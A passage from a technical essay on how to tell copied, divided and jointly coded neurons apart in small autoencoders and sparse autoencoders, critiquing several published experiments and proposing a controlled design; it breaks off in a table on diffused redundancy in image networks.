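Suppose neurons A, B and C together reconstruct the top bar perfectly at strength 1. If they are copies that each supply a third of that strength, removing one leaves the bar at two-thirds strength, for a squared error of $(1/3)^2$, or about 0.11. Removing all three gives an error of 1, which is three times the sum of the separate errors. If each neuron instead reconstructs the whole bar on a different third of the images, removing one gives an error of 1 on those images and 0 on the others. The average error is then about 0.33, and the three separate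 errors add up to 1, the same as the error from removing all three.

The earlier case of a bar built equally from three perpendicular atoms is an example of a joint code. The table gives the average squared error on top-bar images.

| Neurons removed | Copies | Divided feature | Joint code |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 0.11 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Two | 0.44 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Three | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The joint code and the divided feature give the same average losses, but distribute them differently across images. Removing A from the divided feature causes a loss of 1 on a third of the top-bar images and none on the rest. Removing A from the joint code causes a loss of 0.33 on every top-bar image and also damages images of row 2. If the joint code's atoms point in similar directions instead of being perpendicular, its losses move towards those of copies.

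The excess for copies depends on using squared error. If the loss is instead the drop in the bar's brightness, each copy accounts for a third and the losses add up. If the bar counts as detected when it keeps at least half its brightness, removing one copy has no effect, but after removing two the bar is no longer detected.

In *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks*, Meyes, Lu and colleagues (2019) treated a pair of neurons as redundant if removing both reduced classification accuracy by more than the sum of the reductions from removing each alone. They found such pairs in a small MNIST classifier with 20 neurons in its first hidden layer. *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* (2026) uses the opposite criterion. It measures how removing SAE latents in a model of cell biology changes latents in a later layer, and counts the removed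 latents as redundant if their joint effect is *smaller* than the sum of their separate effects. For each of eight groups of three latents, the study tested all seven combinations, from each latent alone to all three together, which is the right design for A, B and C.

However, a joint effect smaller than the sum of the individual effects can arise without any spare neurons. Suppose a later neuron fires only when all three neurons of a joint code are active. Removing any one of the three silences the later neuron, and removing the other two changes nothing more, so the joint effect is a third of the sum. By the second criterion the three are redundant, although the network needs all of them. The researcher should therefore choose the measure first and work out how duplicate neurons would affect it.

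If removing one neuron barely affects performance, the neuron may be duplicated or useless. In the classifier that Meyes and colleagues tested, removing any one of four first-layer neurons made little difference, and the incoming weights of all four had hardly changed during training. Removing a whole set of suspected copies together distinguishes the two cases, because performance drops a lot only if the neurons are copies.

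The measured effect of removing a neuron also depends on the value that replaces its activity. An "any bar" neuron that fires at strength 1 is active on 88 per cent of images, so setting it to zero gives an average squared error of 0.88. Most of that error comes from removing a constant that the decoder could have supplied by itself. Setting the neuron to its mean gives an error of only 0.10, which is a fairer estimate of the information it carries.

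### Refitting the decoder

After removing A, one can freeze the encoder and refit the decoder weights by least squares. If the neurons are copies, the decoder columns of B and C each grow by half, and the loss from removing A disappears. *Understanding Neural Networks and Individual Neuron Importance via Information-Ordered Cumulative Ablation* (2018) uses the same reasoning to criticize scores that rate neurons one at a time. Two neurons with identical outputs can both score as important, even though either could replace the other once the outgoing weights are adjusted.

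Refitting hardly helps when the neurons divide the feature, because B and C are silent on the images that A responded to. The decoder can only add a faint top bar to every image on which both are silent. The table shows how much of the variance in the top bar's presence a linear decoder using only these three neurons fails to explain. Each neuron is either on or off, and the bar appears in one image in eight.

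| Arrangement | All three present | A removed | A removed, decoder refitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies | 0% | 13% | 0% |
| Divided feature | 0% | 38% | 36% |
| Joint code | 28% | 44% | 36% |

The joint code starts with an error because A, B and C also fire for other bars. In the full network, other neurons help the decoder correct this error. After A is removed, refitting removes nearly half of the added loss because B and C both still respond to the top bar.

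A successful refit of the whole layer doesn't show that A has a copy, because the new decoder can use any of the other 29 neurons and may recover A's contribution even if no single neuron resembles A. This happened in the wide classifiers of Doimo and colleagues, where a large random group of neurons could predict the rest of the layer. A direct test for copies is to predict A's activity from B's with a single scale factor. If that fails but the full refit succeeds, the layer is redundant without containing a copy of A.

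Retraining the encoder as well would be a different test. Meyes and colleagues repeatedly removed filters from a layer of VGG-19, a large image classifier, and retrained the network each time. With about 20 per cent of the layer's filters left, the network's accuracy recovered to within four percentage points of the original. Retraining can teach the remaining filters new features, so this recovery doesn't show that the removed filters were copies of them.

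### How many neurons must one read together?

Another way to recognize a joint code is to measure how well each neuron alone predicts the feature. In the last example, a linear readout of one neuron explains all the variance in whether the top bar is present if the neurons are copies, 30 per cent if they divide the feature, and 47 per cent in the joint code. A readout that signals the bar only when all three neurons of the joint code are on does much better, and about 99 per cent of its positive readings are correct.

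Ehrlich, Schneider and colleagues (2022), in *A Measure of the Complexity of Neural Representations*, developed a general measure of this kind based on information theory. Mutual information measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. Information about a feature $T$ can be unique to one neuron, redundant (available from either of two), or synergistic (available only from both together). For two neurons,

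$$I(T; A, B) - I(T; A) - I(T; B) = \text{synergy} - \text{redundancy}$$

Mutual information gives only the difference between redundancy and synergy, so a pair of neurons with much of both can look like a pair with neither. Ehrlich and colleagues separate the two with partial information decomposition, which requires an extra definition of redundancy. They then calculate the average number of neurons one must read together to obtain a piece of information. This average is 1 when all the information is available from single neurons, and equals the total number of neurons when none is available without reading all of them.

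This average identifies joint codes but not copies. One top-bar detector and three copies of it both score 1, so copies show up only in the separate redundancy term. The method suits small groups better than whole layers, since five neurons have 7,579 terms and six have over 7.8 million. It also requires networks that use a few discrete activation levels. With continuous activations, the mutual information between a layer and its input is usually infinite or fixed by the data, so it can't be used to identify the arrangement.

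### A sparse layer proves nothing about copies

Researchers often support a sparse coding explanation by showing that the layer is sparse. Three common measures of sparseness summarize a list of $N$ activities $r_1, \dots, r_N$, none of them negative. The Treves–Rolls measure divides the square of the mean by the mean of the squares:

$$S = \frac{\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_i r_i\right)^2}{\frac{1}{N}\sum_i r_i^2}$$

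As *Creative destruction* explains, it ranges from $1/N$ when one unit is active to 1 when all are equally active, so a lower value means a sparser code. Many studies, such as *Emergence of sparse coding, balance and decorrelation*, report $1 - S$ instead, so that higher means sparser. The Hoyer measure compares the sum of the activities with the length of the vector:

$$\text{Hoyer} = \frac{\sqrt{N} - \sum_i r_i \big/ \sqrt{\sum_i r_i^2}}{\sqrt{N} - 1}$$

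The Gini index, which economists use for inequality of income, sorts the activities from smallest, $r_{(1)}$, to largest, $r_{(N)}$:

$$\text{Gini} = 1 - 2\sum_{k=1}^{N} \frac{r_{(k)}}{\sum_i r_i}\left(\frac{N - k + \frac{1}{2}}{N}\right)$$

Each formula gives population sparseness when applied to all neurons' responses to one image, and lifetime sparseness when applied to one neuron's responses across images. *Contrast normalization contributes to a biologically-plausible model of receptive-field development* notes that the two can be poorly correlated, so a study should report both.

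None of these measures can detect copies. If an image contains only the top bar and the layer has three copies of a top-bar detector, three of the 32 neurons are active. The same number are active if the image contains three bars and each has its own neuron. When the active neurons are all equally active, the two lists of activities are the same apart from their order, so every measure gives both the same score.

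In *Comparing Measures of Sparsity*, Hurley and Rickard (2008) proposed six properties that a sparsity measure should have. Of the fifteen measures they compared, only the Gini index has all six. One property, cloning, is that duplicating every activity leaves the score unchanged, so the Gini index gives a layer the same score after every neuron in it is duplicated. Another is that adding inactive units raises the score.

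| Active neurons | 1 − Treves–Rolls | Hoyer | Gini |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 32 | 0.91 | 0.84 | 0.91 |
| 6 of 64, after duplicating every neuron | 0.91 | 0.79 | 0.91 |
| 3 of 64, after adding 32 dead neurons | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.95 |

The Gini index and the Treves–Rolls measure don't change when every neuron gains an exact copy. The Hoyer score falls, but a fall could have other causes, such as more bars in the images. Dead neurons make a layer look sparser by every measure, so one should exclude them before calculating the scores.

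As Ramos and colleagues pointed out, a layer also scores as sparse if the same few neurons fire for every image. Lehky, Tanaka and Sereno (2021), in *Pseudosparse neural coding in the visual system of primates*, call this pseudosparseness. They measure it by correlating the population's responses to different images, with 0 for a genuinely sparse code and 1 when every image produces the same pattern. They found values between 0.59 and 0.98 in recordings from several areas of the macaque cortex. This check is worth adding, but it too misses duplicate neurons, because duplicating every neuron does not change the correlation between the responses to two images.

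Tracking whether a layer becomes sparser as it learns also doesn't help. Zylberberg and DeWeese (2013), in *Sparse Coding Models Can Exhibit Decreasing Sparseness while Learning Sparse Codes*, trained two sparse coding models on natural images. Either model could become more or less sparse during training, depending on the starting conditions, and one of them ended with similar features and similar sparseness whether its sparseness had risen or fallen.

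### Data with known features

Most of these tests require knowing which images contain the feature, so artificial data are best. The bars images would be enough for a small autoencoder. On a larger scale, *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) generates data from 16,384 known feature directions in 768 dimensions. The user can make features correlated, allow one to appear only alongside another, or prevent two from appearing together. An experimenter could therefore deliberately create the look-alike features from the previous section and check whether a test detects them.

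Matching neurons to known features helps separate the arrangements. *SynthSAEBench* treats each latent as a detector for the known feature whose direction best matches its decoder column. Precision is the share of the latent's active inputs that contain the feature, and recall is the share of the feature's inputs on which the latent is active. A copy of a perfect top-bar detector scores 1 on both. A neuron that handles a third of the top-bar images has precision 1 but recall 0.33. Neuron A in the joint code has recall 1 but precision 0.53, because it also fires for row 2.

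Summary scores can hide this difference. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also report uniqueness, the number of different known features that the latents match, divided by the number of latents. With 32 neurons and sixteen bars, uniqueness cannot exceed 0.5, and it counts copies the same way as neurons that divide a feature. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) describes another score that pairs latents with features one to one and averages the similarity of the pairs. When there are more latents than features, the surplus latents stay unpaired, so copies do not affect this score.

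Before counting copies, one should check that the network has learned the features. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained four kinds of SAE, each with 3,200 latents, on data they built from 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions. When all features were equally common, three kinds explained about 67 per cent of the variance but recovered almost none of the features, and one of these matched only three. The fourth, a TopK SAE, recovered 99.9 per cent of the features. A group of similar latents in one of the failed SAEs would be weak evidence of how a good sparse code handles redundancy.

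### Changing the training conditions

If sparse coding explains the arrangement, changing the sparsity penalty should change it. The experiment needs networks with no penalty as a control, and networks with several different penalty weights. Lee and colleagues describe an earlier experiment on artificial data in which an SAE recovered the true features only within a middle range of L1 weights. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) found that when an SAE is allowed too few active latents, it mixes correlated features, even if the features are perpendicular. If the penalty is too heavy, the look-alike neurons may be such mixtures.

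Varying the layer's width would test whether the redundant neurons form joint codes. Varying the amount of dropout or latent noise would test whether they protect against noise, and varying the initial weights would test whether they are copies left over from training. The SAEs that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend for their benchmark have only 4,096 latents for 16,384 features, so a study of spare neurons would need wider ones.

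The table shows what each explanation predicts for three neurons that seem to detect the top bar. The measurements in the first four rows need only a trained network, while those in the last four require retraining. An asterisk marks a prediction that at least one other explanation shares.

| Test | Sparse coding (L1) | Protection against noise | Left over from training | Joint code | Different features |
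|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation on top-bar images | Negative | Near 1* | Near 1* | High | Often near 0 |
| Match to the top bar | High precision, low recall | Both high* | Both high* | Low precision, high recall | At least one fits another feature better |
| Loss from removing all three, compared with the sum | Equal* | Up to 3 times* | Up to 3 times* | Equal if atoms are perpendicular* | About equal* |
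| Refit the decoder after removing one | Loss stays* | Loss disappears* | Loss disappears* | Partly repaired | Loss stays* |
| Train without the sparsity penalty | Arrangement fades | Persists* | Persists* | Persists* | Persists* |
| Widen the layer | Narrower cases | More copies* | More copies* | Less sharing | No change |
| Train without dropout or latent noise | No change* | Copies disappear | No change* | No change* | No change* |
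| Larger initial weights, no weight decay | No change* | No change* | Fewer copies | No change* | No change* |

No test on the finished network separates copies that protect against noise from copies left over from training. The training tests separate them only imperfectly, because dropout can itself make neurons align. Sparse coding is easier to distinguish from these two explanations, but it shares some predictions with a third, that the neurons represent different features that only look alike. The measurements involving the penalty and the known features distinguish sparse coding from this third explanation.

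### Seeds, baselines and a criterion fixed beforehand

A million test images can establish the correlation between A and B in one trained network very precisely, but they can't show whether another training run would produce the same arrangement. For that question, each trained network is a single observation. Meyes and colleagues trained 20 more classifiers from different initial weights. In most of them, the amount of change in a neuron's incoming weights predicted its importance, but which classes relied on particular neurons varied from network to network.

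Similar neurons can also exist before training. For random encoder weights applied to the bars images, a rough calculation gives a pre-ReLU correlation of about 0.25 for a typical pair of neurons and about 0.65 for the most similar of the 496 pairs in a layer of 32. The experiment should therefore repeat every measurement on an untrained network. Korznikov and colleagues, whose partly random SAEs did almost as well as trained ones in automated labelling, found similar results on other tests. When single latents had to identify known concepts, the partly random SAEs scored 0.69 and the trained ones 0.72. On precise edits to the model's behaviour, the scores were 0.73 for the partly random SAEs and 0.72 for the trained ones.

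Shuffling each neuron's activities separately among only the top-bar images gives a baseline that keeps the neurons' shared response to the bar. If two real neurons fire together less often than their shuffled versions, one tends to fire in place of the other when the bar is present, as sparse coding predicts. Shuffling among all the images keeps each neuron's firing rate but removes the shared response, so any two top-bar detectors will look more alike than chance.

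Searching a layer for interesting groups also produces false positives. With 496 pairs and a significance level of 5 per cent, about 25 pairs would pass by chance if none were related. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (Enkhbayar, 2025) deals with a similar problem by giving each SAE latent an artificial counterpart that has the same correlations with the other latents but no link of its own to the label under study. A latent counts as a discovery only if it outscores its counterpart by a margin chosen to keep the expected share of false discoveries below 10 per cent. For the bars network, a simpler precaution is to choose the groups using half of the images and test them on the other half.

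A decisive experiment could train autoencoders with every combination of four widths (8, 16, 32 and 64 neurons), five L1 weights including zero, three dropout rates including zero, and two scales of initial weights. With ten seeds for each of the 120 settings, that makes 1,200 networks, which is feasible for autoencoders this small. Fixing the length of the decoder columns and leaving out weight decay would keep column length and weight decay from favouring or penalizing copies.

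The experimenter would write down the criteria before training, which matters more than the exact thresholds. Two neurons might count as copies if they correlate above 0.95 on top-bar images of varying brightness, both have precision and recall above 0.9, and refitting the decoder recovers at least 90 per cent of the loss from removing either. They might count as dividing the feature if their correlation on top-bar images is negative, both have precision above 0.9 but recall below 0.9, and refitting recovers less than 20 per cent of the loss.

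Sparse coding would gain support if divided features were more common with an L1 penalty than without one in at least nine of the ten seeds. If the penalty had no effect, that would happen by chance about 1 per cent of the time. If divided features were just as common without the penalty, sparse coding would not be needed to explain them. Copies that appear only with dropout would suggest that the copies protect against noise, and copies that appear only with small initial weights would suggest that they result from training.

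A heavy penalty can also kill neurons, which leaves fewer that could be copies. A fall in the number of copies would then be no evidence of how the remaining neurons share their features. A fair comparison is with a narrower network that has no penalty and the same number of live neurons.

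## What have experiments on small autoencoders shown?

Four projects have covered parts of that design with small autoencoders. They compare networks with and without a sparsity penalty, build data from known features, make a wide layer extremely sparse, and look for digit features in MNIST. None was designed to separate the explanations for redundant neurons, but their results are relevant to several of the predictions.

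### Place fields with and without a penalty

The hippocampus, a brain region involved in memory and navigation, contains place cells, which fire only when an animal is in a certain part of its surroundings (the cell's place field). Amil, Freire and Verschure (2024), in *Discretization of continuous input spaces in the hippocampal autoencoder*, showed that autoencoders can develop similar neurons. They took 10,000 images at random positions and angles in each of four virtual arenas, and trained separate networks on each arena. Each image consisted of 21,168 numbers, and the latent layer had 1,000 ReLU neurons. "Dense" networks were trained with only a reconstruction loss, while "sparse" networks also had a penalty on activity. Training stopped at the same reconstruction error for both kinds.

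Many neurons in the dense networks fired almost everywhere in the arena, while most neurons in the sparse networks had one or two place fields. A linear readout of the whole layer predicted position about equally well in both, so the sparsity penalty changed how information about position was distributed across the neurons but not how much of it they carried. Because the dense networks are a true control, this is good evidence that the penalty caused the difference.

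It is weaker evidence about sparse coding in its usual form, because the penalty was not L1 but

$$\frac{\lambda}{mn}\,\|I - Z^\top Z\|_F$$

The matrix $Z$ has a row for each of the $m$ images in a training batch and a column for each of the $n$ neurons. Each diagonal entry of $Z^\top Z$ is one neuron's squared activity summed over the batch, and each off-diagonal entry is the product of two neurons' activities summed over the batch. The penalty measures how far $Z^\top Z$ is from the identity matrix $I$, which has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. ReLU activities can't be negative, so an off-diagonal entry is zero only if the two neurons never fire for the same image.

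If two neurons fire for different images, each with a total squared activity of 1, the distance from the identity is 0. For two exact copies, the distance is at least 1, which is also the distance for one active neuron and one silent one. An L1 penalty is the same whether one atom is used or its activity is split between two copies, but this penalty falls when two neurons divide the images between them. It is more like the inhibitory connections in Földiák's network than like L1. The pressure is weaker in a full batch because, with 1,000 neurons and only 256 images, not every neuron can have its own image, and several can share one without increasing the penalty. Amil and colleagues chose this penalty because L1 gave less reliable results and left more neurons dead.

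The decoder weights are also consistent with one feature being split among several neurons. In the sparse networks, neurons had nearly uncorrelated activity but similar decoder columns, as expected if they reconstruct similar images at different times. But the similarity could also come from the background. All images of an arena show the same floor and walls, and if only a few neurons are active at a time, each may have to reconstruct part of that background.

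The decoder columns in the dense networks were nearly perpendicular, but these networks could still contain copies. Copies can have any decoder columns, since only the weighted sum of those columns affects the output. The dense networks may have kept some of the near-perpendicularity of their random starting weights, because random columns with 6,400 entries, the length used here, have a typical cosine similarity of only about 0.01.

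Place fields can make different neurons look alike. A field had to cover at least 3 per cent of the arena to count. If 500 of the 1,000 neurons had one field of the minimum size, an average point would lie in 15 fields. Those 15 neurons would seem redundant on a map of the arena, yet they could respond to views in different directions. Amil and colleagues partly addressed this by placing the images on a two-dimensional map of visual similarity and measuring how much the neurons' preferred regions overlapped. The overlap tended to be much lower in the sparse networks. However, the regions came only from images that strongly activated each neuron, as with neurons P and Q.

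In another experiment, networks with 100 latent neurons learned to reconstruct one-second tones between 10 and 80 Hz. With the penalty, each neuron responded to its own narrow band of frequencies, and together the bands covered the whole range. When most training tones were close to 45 Hz, the bands clustered around that frequency. Sparse coding predicts this, since it should assign more neurons to common inputs. But the penalty also pushes every neuron towards the same total activity, which alone would concentrate neurons around the frequencies that produce the most activity.

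Amil and colleagues examined what individual neurons represented by setting one neuron to its maximum, silencing the rest and decoding the result. The decoded image often resembled a training image. This method shows what a neuron contributes to the output, but not whether another neuron could replace it. Two neurons that divide a feature could produce nearly identical pictures, and two copies could produce different pictures if their decoder columns differ.

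The role of the dense neurons therefore remains unclear. They might have formed a joint code, or some might have been copies. Weight decay can't have created any copies, because training didn't use it.

### When there are more latents than features

Nobody knows the true features of the arena images. In *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders* (2022), Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge of Conjecture, an AI safety company, avoided this problem by building data from 512 known directions in 256 dimensions. Each input was a sum of a few of these directions, each scaled by a random strength between 0 and 1. Some directions were more common than others, and some tended to occur together. The autoencoder had an L1 penalty and decoder columns of unit length.

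The experiments scored each autoencoder by finding the decoder column most similar to each true feature and averaging these cosine similarities. With 512 latents, the score was high when the L1 weight was between about 0.03 and 0.3. With a much smaller weight, the autoencoder still reconstructed its inputs well, but its latents no longer matched the true features.

The more relevant experiment used up to eight times as many latents as features. The autoencoder still recovered nearly all the features, though the score fell slightly as the layer grew. At eight times the width there are 4,096 latents, and the score depends on at most 512 of them. The score would be the same whether the rest were dead, copied other latents or represented combinations of features.

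Conjecture's researchers pointed out that their score can't detect copies. They expected the surplus latents to be dead or to repeat existing features, and most of the repeats to die eventually in favour of the most accurate one. They also counted dead latents and found many in the largest layers, but their plot stops at 100, so it can't show how many of the 3,584 surplus latents were still active.

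The best L1 code would use the surplus latents for combinations of features, as with the bars. Because feature strengths vary in these data, a combined atom reduces total activity less than it would with the equally bright bars. For example, if two perpendicular features have strengths 1 and 0.2, an atom halfway between them can supply the 0.2 they share, and the first feature's own atom can supply the remaining 0.8. This lowers the total activity from 1.2 to about 1.08. An experimenter could look for such atoms by checking whether a latent's decoder column lies between two true features.

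The experiments divided the L1 term by the number of latents, so widening the layer also weakened the penalty. Sharkey regretted this choice in a later comment on the post. At the same L1 weight, a layer eight times as wide gets only an eighth of the penalty for the same activity. This probably explains why larger layers seemed to need a higher L1 weight. It also means the results at a fixed L1 weight don't isolate the effect of having spare neurons.

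An appendix to the post reports that autoencoders trained to remove noise from their inputs also recovered the true features. They were usually slightly less accurate than those with an L1 penalty, and they needed the noise to be within a narrower range. In this test, all features were equally common and independent. So when each latent in a layer matches a feature, an L1 penalty is not necessarily the cause.

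*[Replication] Conjecture's Sparse Coding in Toy Models* reproduced the main toy result with public code, since the original code was proprietary, and mentions further replications by Trenton Bricken and Adam Shai. It plots the same kinds of quantities as the original, including a count of dead latents that stops at 100. The replication makes the recovery of features more credible, but doesn't show what the surplus latents do. The SAE in *Broken Latents* had only eight latents, so one could inspect all of them and find the duplicate.

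Conjecture also trained SAEs on a small six-layer language model. In the layer they describe, no latents died even in the largest SAEs, and SAEs of different sizes often learned quite different features. The post suggested, with many caveats, that a model with 256 dimensions might represent more than 100,000 features. Sharkey later regretted giving that number and strongly suspected that the SAEs had not trained long enough. If so, many of the latents may have been not fully trained, rather than specialised or duplicated.

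### Neurons that die under heavy sparsity

More recently, Roy, Misra and Singh (2026) showed in *Fundamental Limits of Neural Network Sparsification* how often spare latents can end up silent. They attached an SAE with 8,192 latents to a layer of a variational autoencoder and trained the two together. Over 50 passes through the data, they cut the number of latents that could be active for one image from 500 to 50. In other runs, they used an L1 penalty that increased over the same period.

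The images came from two artificial datasets with known factors. dSprites contains white shapes that vary in five factors (shape, size, rotation, horizontal position and vertical position), and Shapes3D contains coloured scenes that vary in six. A latent counted as dead if it was active on fewer than one image in 1,000, and as specialised if its activity had a mutual information above 0.5 with any one factor. The table gives the results at the end of training, averaged over three seeds.

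| Dataset | Method | Dead | Still active | Specialised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites | TopK, 50 active | 34.4% | 5,374 | 1,188 |
| dSprites | L1 | 41.7% | 4,776 | 479 |
| Shapes3D | TopK, 50 active | 62.7% | 3,056 | 328 |
| Shapes3D | L1 | 90.6% | 770 | 86 |

With 500 active latents, only 1.2 per cent had been dead on dSprites and 4.8 per cent on Shapes3D. A hundred further passes at the final setting made little difference, with the dead share rising to 34.7 per cent on dSprites and falling to 59.8 per cent on Shapes3D. Roy and colleagues had also tried to revive dead latents, partly by giving them new weights whenever more than half the layer was dead. This step may never have run on dSprites, where the dead share ended far below half.

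Sparse coding's predictions assume that training comes reasonably close to the best code. The best code would have used most of these latents, so this network is far from it and might also keep duplicates that the best code would not have.

Roy and colleagues attribute the larger number of dead latents under L1 to sparser activity. They report that 99.5 to 99.6 per cent of latents were inactive under L1, compared with 90 per cent under TopK. But TopK kept 50 of 8,192 latents active, which means 99.4 per cent were inactive. Under L1, an average image activated 33 to 41 latents, which isn't much fewer. On Shapes3D, activity per image was therefore roughly similar under the two methods, but TopK had 3,056 working latents and L1 had 770. This suggests that a layer's sparsity doesn't determine whether its spare neurons die or stay in use.

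On dSprites, TopK left 1,188 specialised latents for five factors, or about 238 per factor. This count alone doesn't show redundancy, because a factor such as horizontal position has many values, and latents that respond to different positions are not copies. The study didn't compare the activities of latents that share a factor, so it can't show whether they respond to different values of that factor or duplicate one another.

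The threshold also tends to exclude the narrow latents that sparse coding predicts. A latent that is either on or off can't carry more information about a factor than the entropy of its own activity. If the threshold of 0.5 is in bits, such a latent must fire on at least 11 per cent of images to reach it. With 50 latents active per image, the average working latent on dSprites fires on 0.9 per cent of images, which allows at most 0.08 bits. A fall in the number of latents counted as specialised could therefore mean that each latent had come to respond to fewer images.

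The same arithmetic casts doubt on the counts. If only 50 latents are active at a time, at most about 450 can each fire on 11 per cent of images. The scores of the 1,188 specialised latents must therefore come from differences in activation strength, from activity measured before the TopK cutoff, or from the way the study estimated mutual information. The paper's dSprites counts are also inconsistent. One table gives 1,188 specialised latents with 50 active, while another gives 328 with 50 active, down from 1,188 with 500 active. The results of the extra training start from 1,188, so that is probably the correct count for 50, in which case the reported fall on dSprites has no support.

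The image reconstruction error stayed stable as latents died, and Roy and colleagues take this to mean that the surviving latents were sufficient. But by their description, the image decoder works from the variational autoencoder's ten latent values, not from the SAE, so the images could stay accurate even if the SAE got worse. The survivors could also have learned new features, like the remaining filters in the retrained VGG-19, because the whole network kept training.

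### Forty-nine directions in a plane

*Welcome to my AI safety project* (Tsujimura, 2025) presents three experiments from a project for an AI safety course. Tsujimura describes them as a draft, carried out over three weeks at four to six hours a week. Readers can check the experiments in detail because the code is published, and Tsujimura encourages them to run and change it.

Each experiment starts with a small network that classifies MNIST digits using 49 hidden neurons. In *Experiment 1*, an autoencoder with no sparsity penalty compresses the 49 activations into two latent neurons. The two latent activations that each hidden neuron produces give it a direction in a plane. During training, these directions gathered around two main ones. Tsujimura notes that some important hidden neurons lay between the two and suggests that they may be partly redundant or share information.

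Forty-nine directions in a plane have to be close together. Even if they were spread evenly around the full circle, neighbours would be only 7.3 degrees apart, with a cosine similarity of 0.99. If the directions were random, each would have on average 2.7 others within 10 degrees. In the original 49 dimensions, random directions have a typical cosine similarity of only 0.14, so two hidden neurons can be unrelated there and still point the same way after the compression.

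The result therefore doesn't show that the hidden neurons are redundant. Testing that would require comparing their activities before the compression. The result also can't show much about redundancy among the latents, since there are only two. If the digits vary in more than two independent ways, two latents are too few to represent them all, so any overlap comes from a shortage of neurons rather than from spare ones.

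### A sparsity level that asks for dense activity

*Experiment 2* repeated the compression with a KL penalty on both the 49 hidden neurons and the two latents, and a "sparsity level" of 0.999. The directions no longer gathered around two main ones, and Tsujimura concluded that sparse features had produced superposition, as they had in Elhage and colleagues' *Toy Models of Superposition*. In that paper, however, a sparsity of 0.999 means that a feature is absent from 99.9 per cent of inputs, whereas Tsujimura's code uses 0.999 as the target for each neuron's mean activity.

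For a target $\rho$ and an actual mean activity $\hat{\rho}$, the penalty on each neuron is

$$\rho \ln\frac{\rho}{\hat{\rho}} + (1-\rho)\ln\frac{1-\rho}{1-\hat{\rho}}$$

It is zero when the two are equal. The table shows its unweighted value for the two targets that Tsujimura compares in the next experiment.

| Mean activity | Penalty, target 0.1 | Penalty, target 0.999 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.02 | 2.98 |
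| 0.1 | 0 | 2.29 |
| 0.5 | 0.37 | 0.69 |
| 0.9 | 1.76 | 0.10 |

A target of 0.999 heavily penalises neurons that are usually quiet and hardly penalises those that are nearly always active. It therefore encourages dense activity, although a comment in the code labels it "sparse". The mistake is understandable, since a higher target means less sparsity. Because the target encouraged dense activity, *Experiment 2* didn't test whether sparse features cause superposition.

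*Experiment 3* bears most directly on redundancy. An SAE with 98 latents learned to reconstruct the 49 hidden activations, once with a target "sparsity level" of 0.1 and once with 0.999. Tsujimura predicted that the higher level would spread each digit's representation over more neurons, and reports that it did. At 0.1, a few latents mattered much more than the rest, while at 0.999, importance was widely distributed.

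With the labels corrected, a lower activity target concentrated importance in a few latents, while a higher target spread it out. This is hardly surprising, and it doesn't support the idea that sparse coding creates redundancy. Even the target of 0.1 doesn't guarantee a sparse code, because a latent can meet it exactly by firing at 0.1 for every image or by firing at 1 for a tenth of the images and at 0 for the rest. Neither network can serve as a no-penalty control.

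The importance score is another source of distortion because it measures how much the loss, including the KL penalty, rises when one latent is set to zero. With the target of 0.999, setting any latent to zero adds about 0.0016 to the weighted penalty, whatever the latent represents, compared with about 0.00013 with the target of 0.1. The whole validation loss was only about 0.006 in both networks, so the added penalty could make the scores noticeably more even at 0.999. Setting latents to zero instead of to their mean also inflates the scores of those that are almost always on, as it did for the "any bar" neuron.

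Tsujimura's two accounts of the outcome also differ. In the notebook, Tsujimura describes importance at 0.999 as widely distributed, but in the project summary reports that only 2 to 5 of the 98 latents strongly influenced the loss for each digit at the same setting. A histogram with a few high values and a broad middle could fit both descriptions, but they imply different answers to whether a digit depends on a few latents or many.

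The notebook's lists show that digits share important latents. Latent 95 is in the top ten for seven of the ten digits, and latents 38 and 67 are in the top ten for six. If the top-ten lists were random, a latent would appear in about one of them on average. Latent 95 might detect a stroke that many digits contain, take part in a joint code, or be active most of the time, as the penalty encourages. It isn't among the top 30 for scrambled images, which made up half of the training data, so it might also distinguish real digits from scrambled ones.

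Tsujimura then kept the 30 most important latents for each digit, set the other 68 to zero and decoded an image. The digits 0, 1, 2, 3, 7 and 9 decoded well, but 4 and 8 did not. This doesn't show that the removed latents were copies, since they may have represented parts of other digits. The code also averages activity over the whole dataset, including scrambled images, rather than over images of the given digit.

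### What is still missing

The table compares the four projects on the conditions that a test of sparse coding needs. For Tsujimura it covers *Experiment 3*.

| Condition | Amil and colleagues | Conjecture | Roy and colleagues | Tsujimura |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control with no penalty | Yes | Light penalties only | No | No |
| Known true features | Position only | Yes, in toy data | Yes | No |
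| Repeated seeds | Separate runs for each arena | None reported | Three | None reported |
| Activities compared on images that share a feature | No | No | No | No |
| Similar neurons removed separately and together | No | No | No | No |

Because of the last two gaps, we can't tell from any of these projects how many copies its networks contained, if any. The projects also didn't test the rival explanations, since none of them varied dropout, latent noise or the size of the initial weights.

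Conjecture's toy data would be the easiest place to test for redundant latents, since the replication's code is public and the true features are known. One could train an SAE with 4,096 latents, list the active latents that best match each of the 512 features, and run the correlation and removal tests on each group. Repeating this with and without the L1 penalty would show whether the penalty causes the redundancy, provided the L1 weight doesn't shrink as the layer widens.

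## Does evidence from larger networks settle it?

Researchers have measured redundancy in image classifiers and language models far larger than the autoencoders above. Some test how many of a network's own neurons are unnecessary. Others train an SAE on the network's activations and look for duplicates among the SAE's latents. An SAE can have duplicate latents even if the network has no duplicate neurons, and vice versa, so the two kinds of result need separate treatment.

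### Dropping neurons at random

Nanda, Speicher and colleagues (2023), in *Diffused Redundancy in Pre-trained Representations*, examined 30 image networks. They trained a new linear classifier on only a random selection of neurons from the last layer before the output, using images from a different dataset. They then looked for the smallest random share of the layer that gave 90 per cent of the accuracy of a classifier trained on the whole layer. The rest counts as redundant for that task. They call the redundancy "diffused" because almost any random selection that is large enough works about equally well.

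The table shows the share of neurons that one could drop from some of these networks.

| Network | Neurons in the layer | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Flowers | Pets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT S-16 | 384 | 70% | 50% | 50% | 80% |
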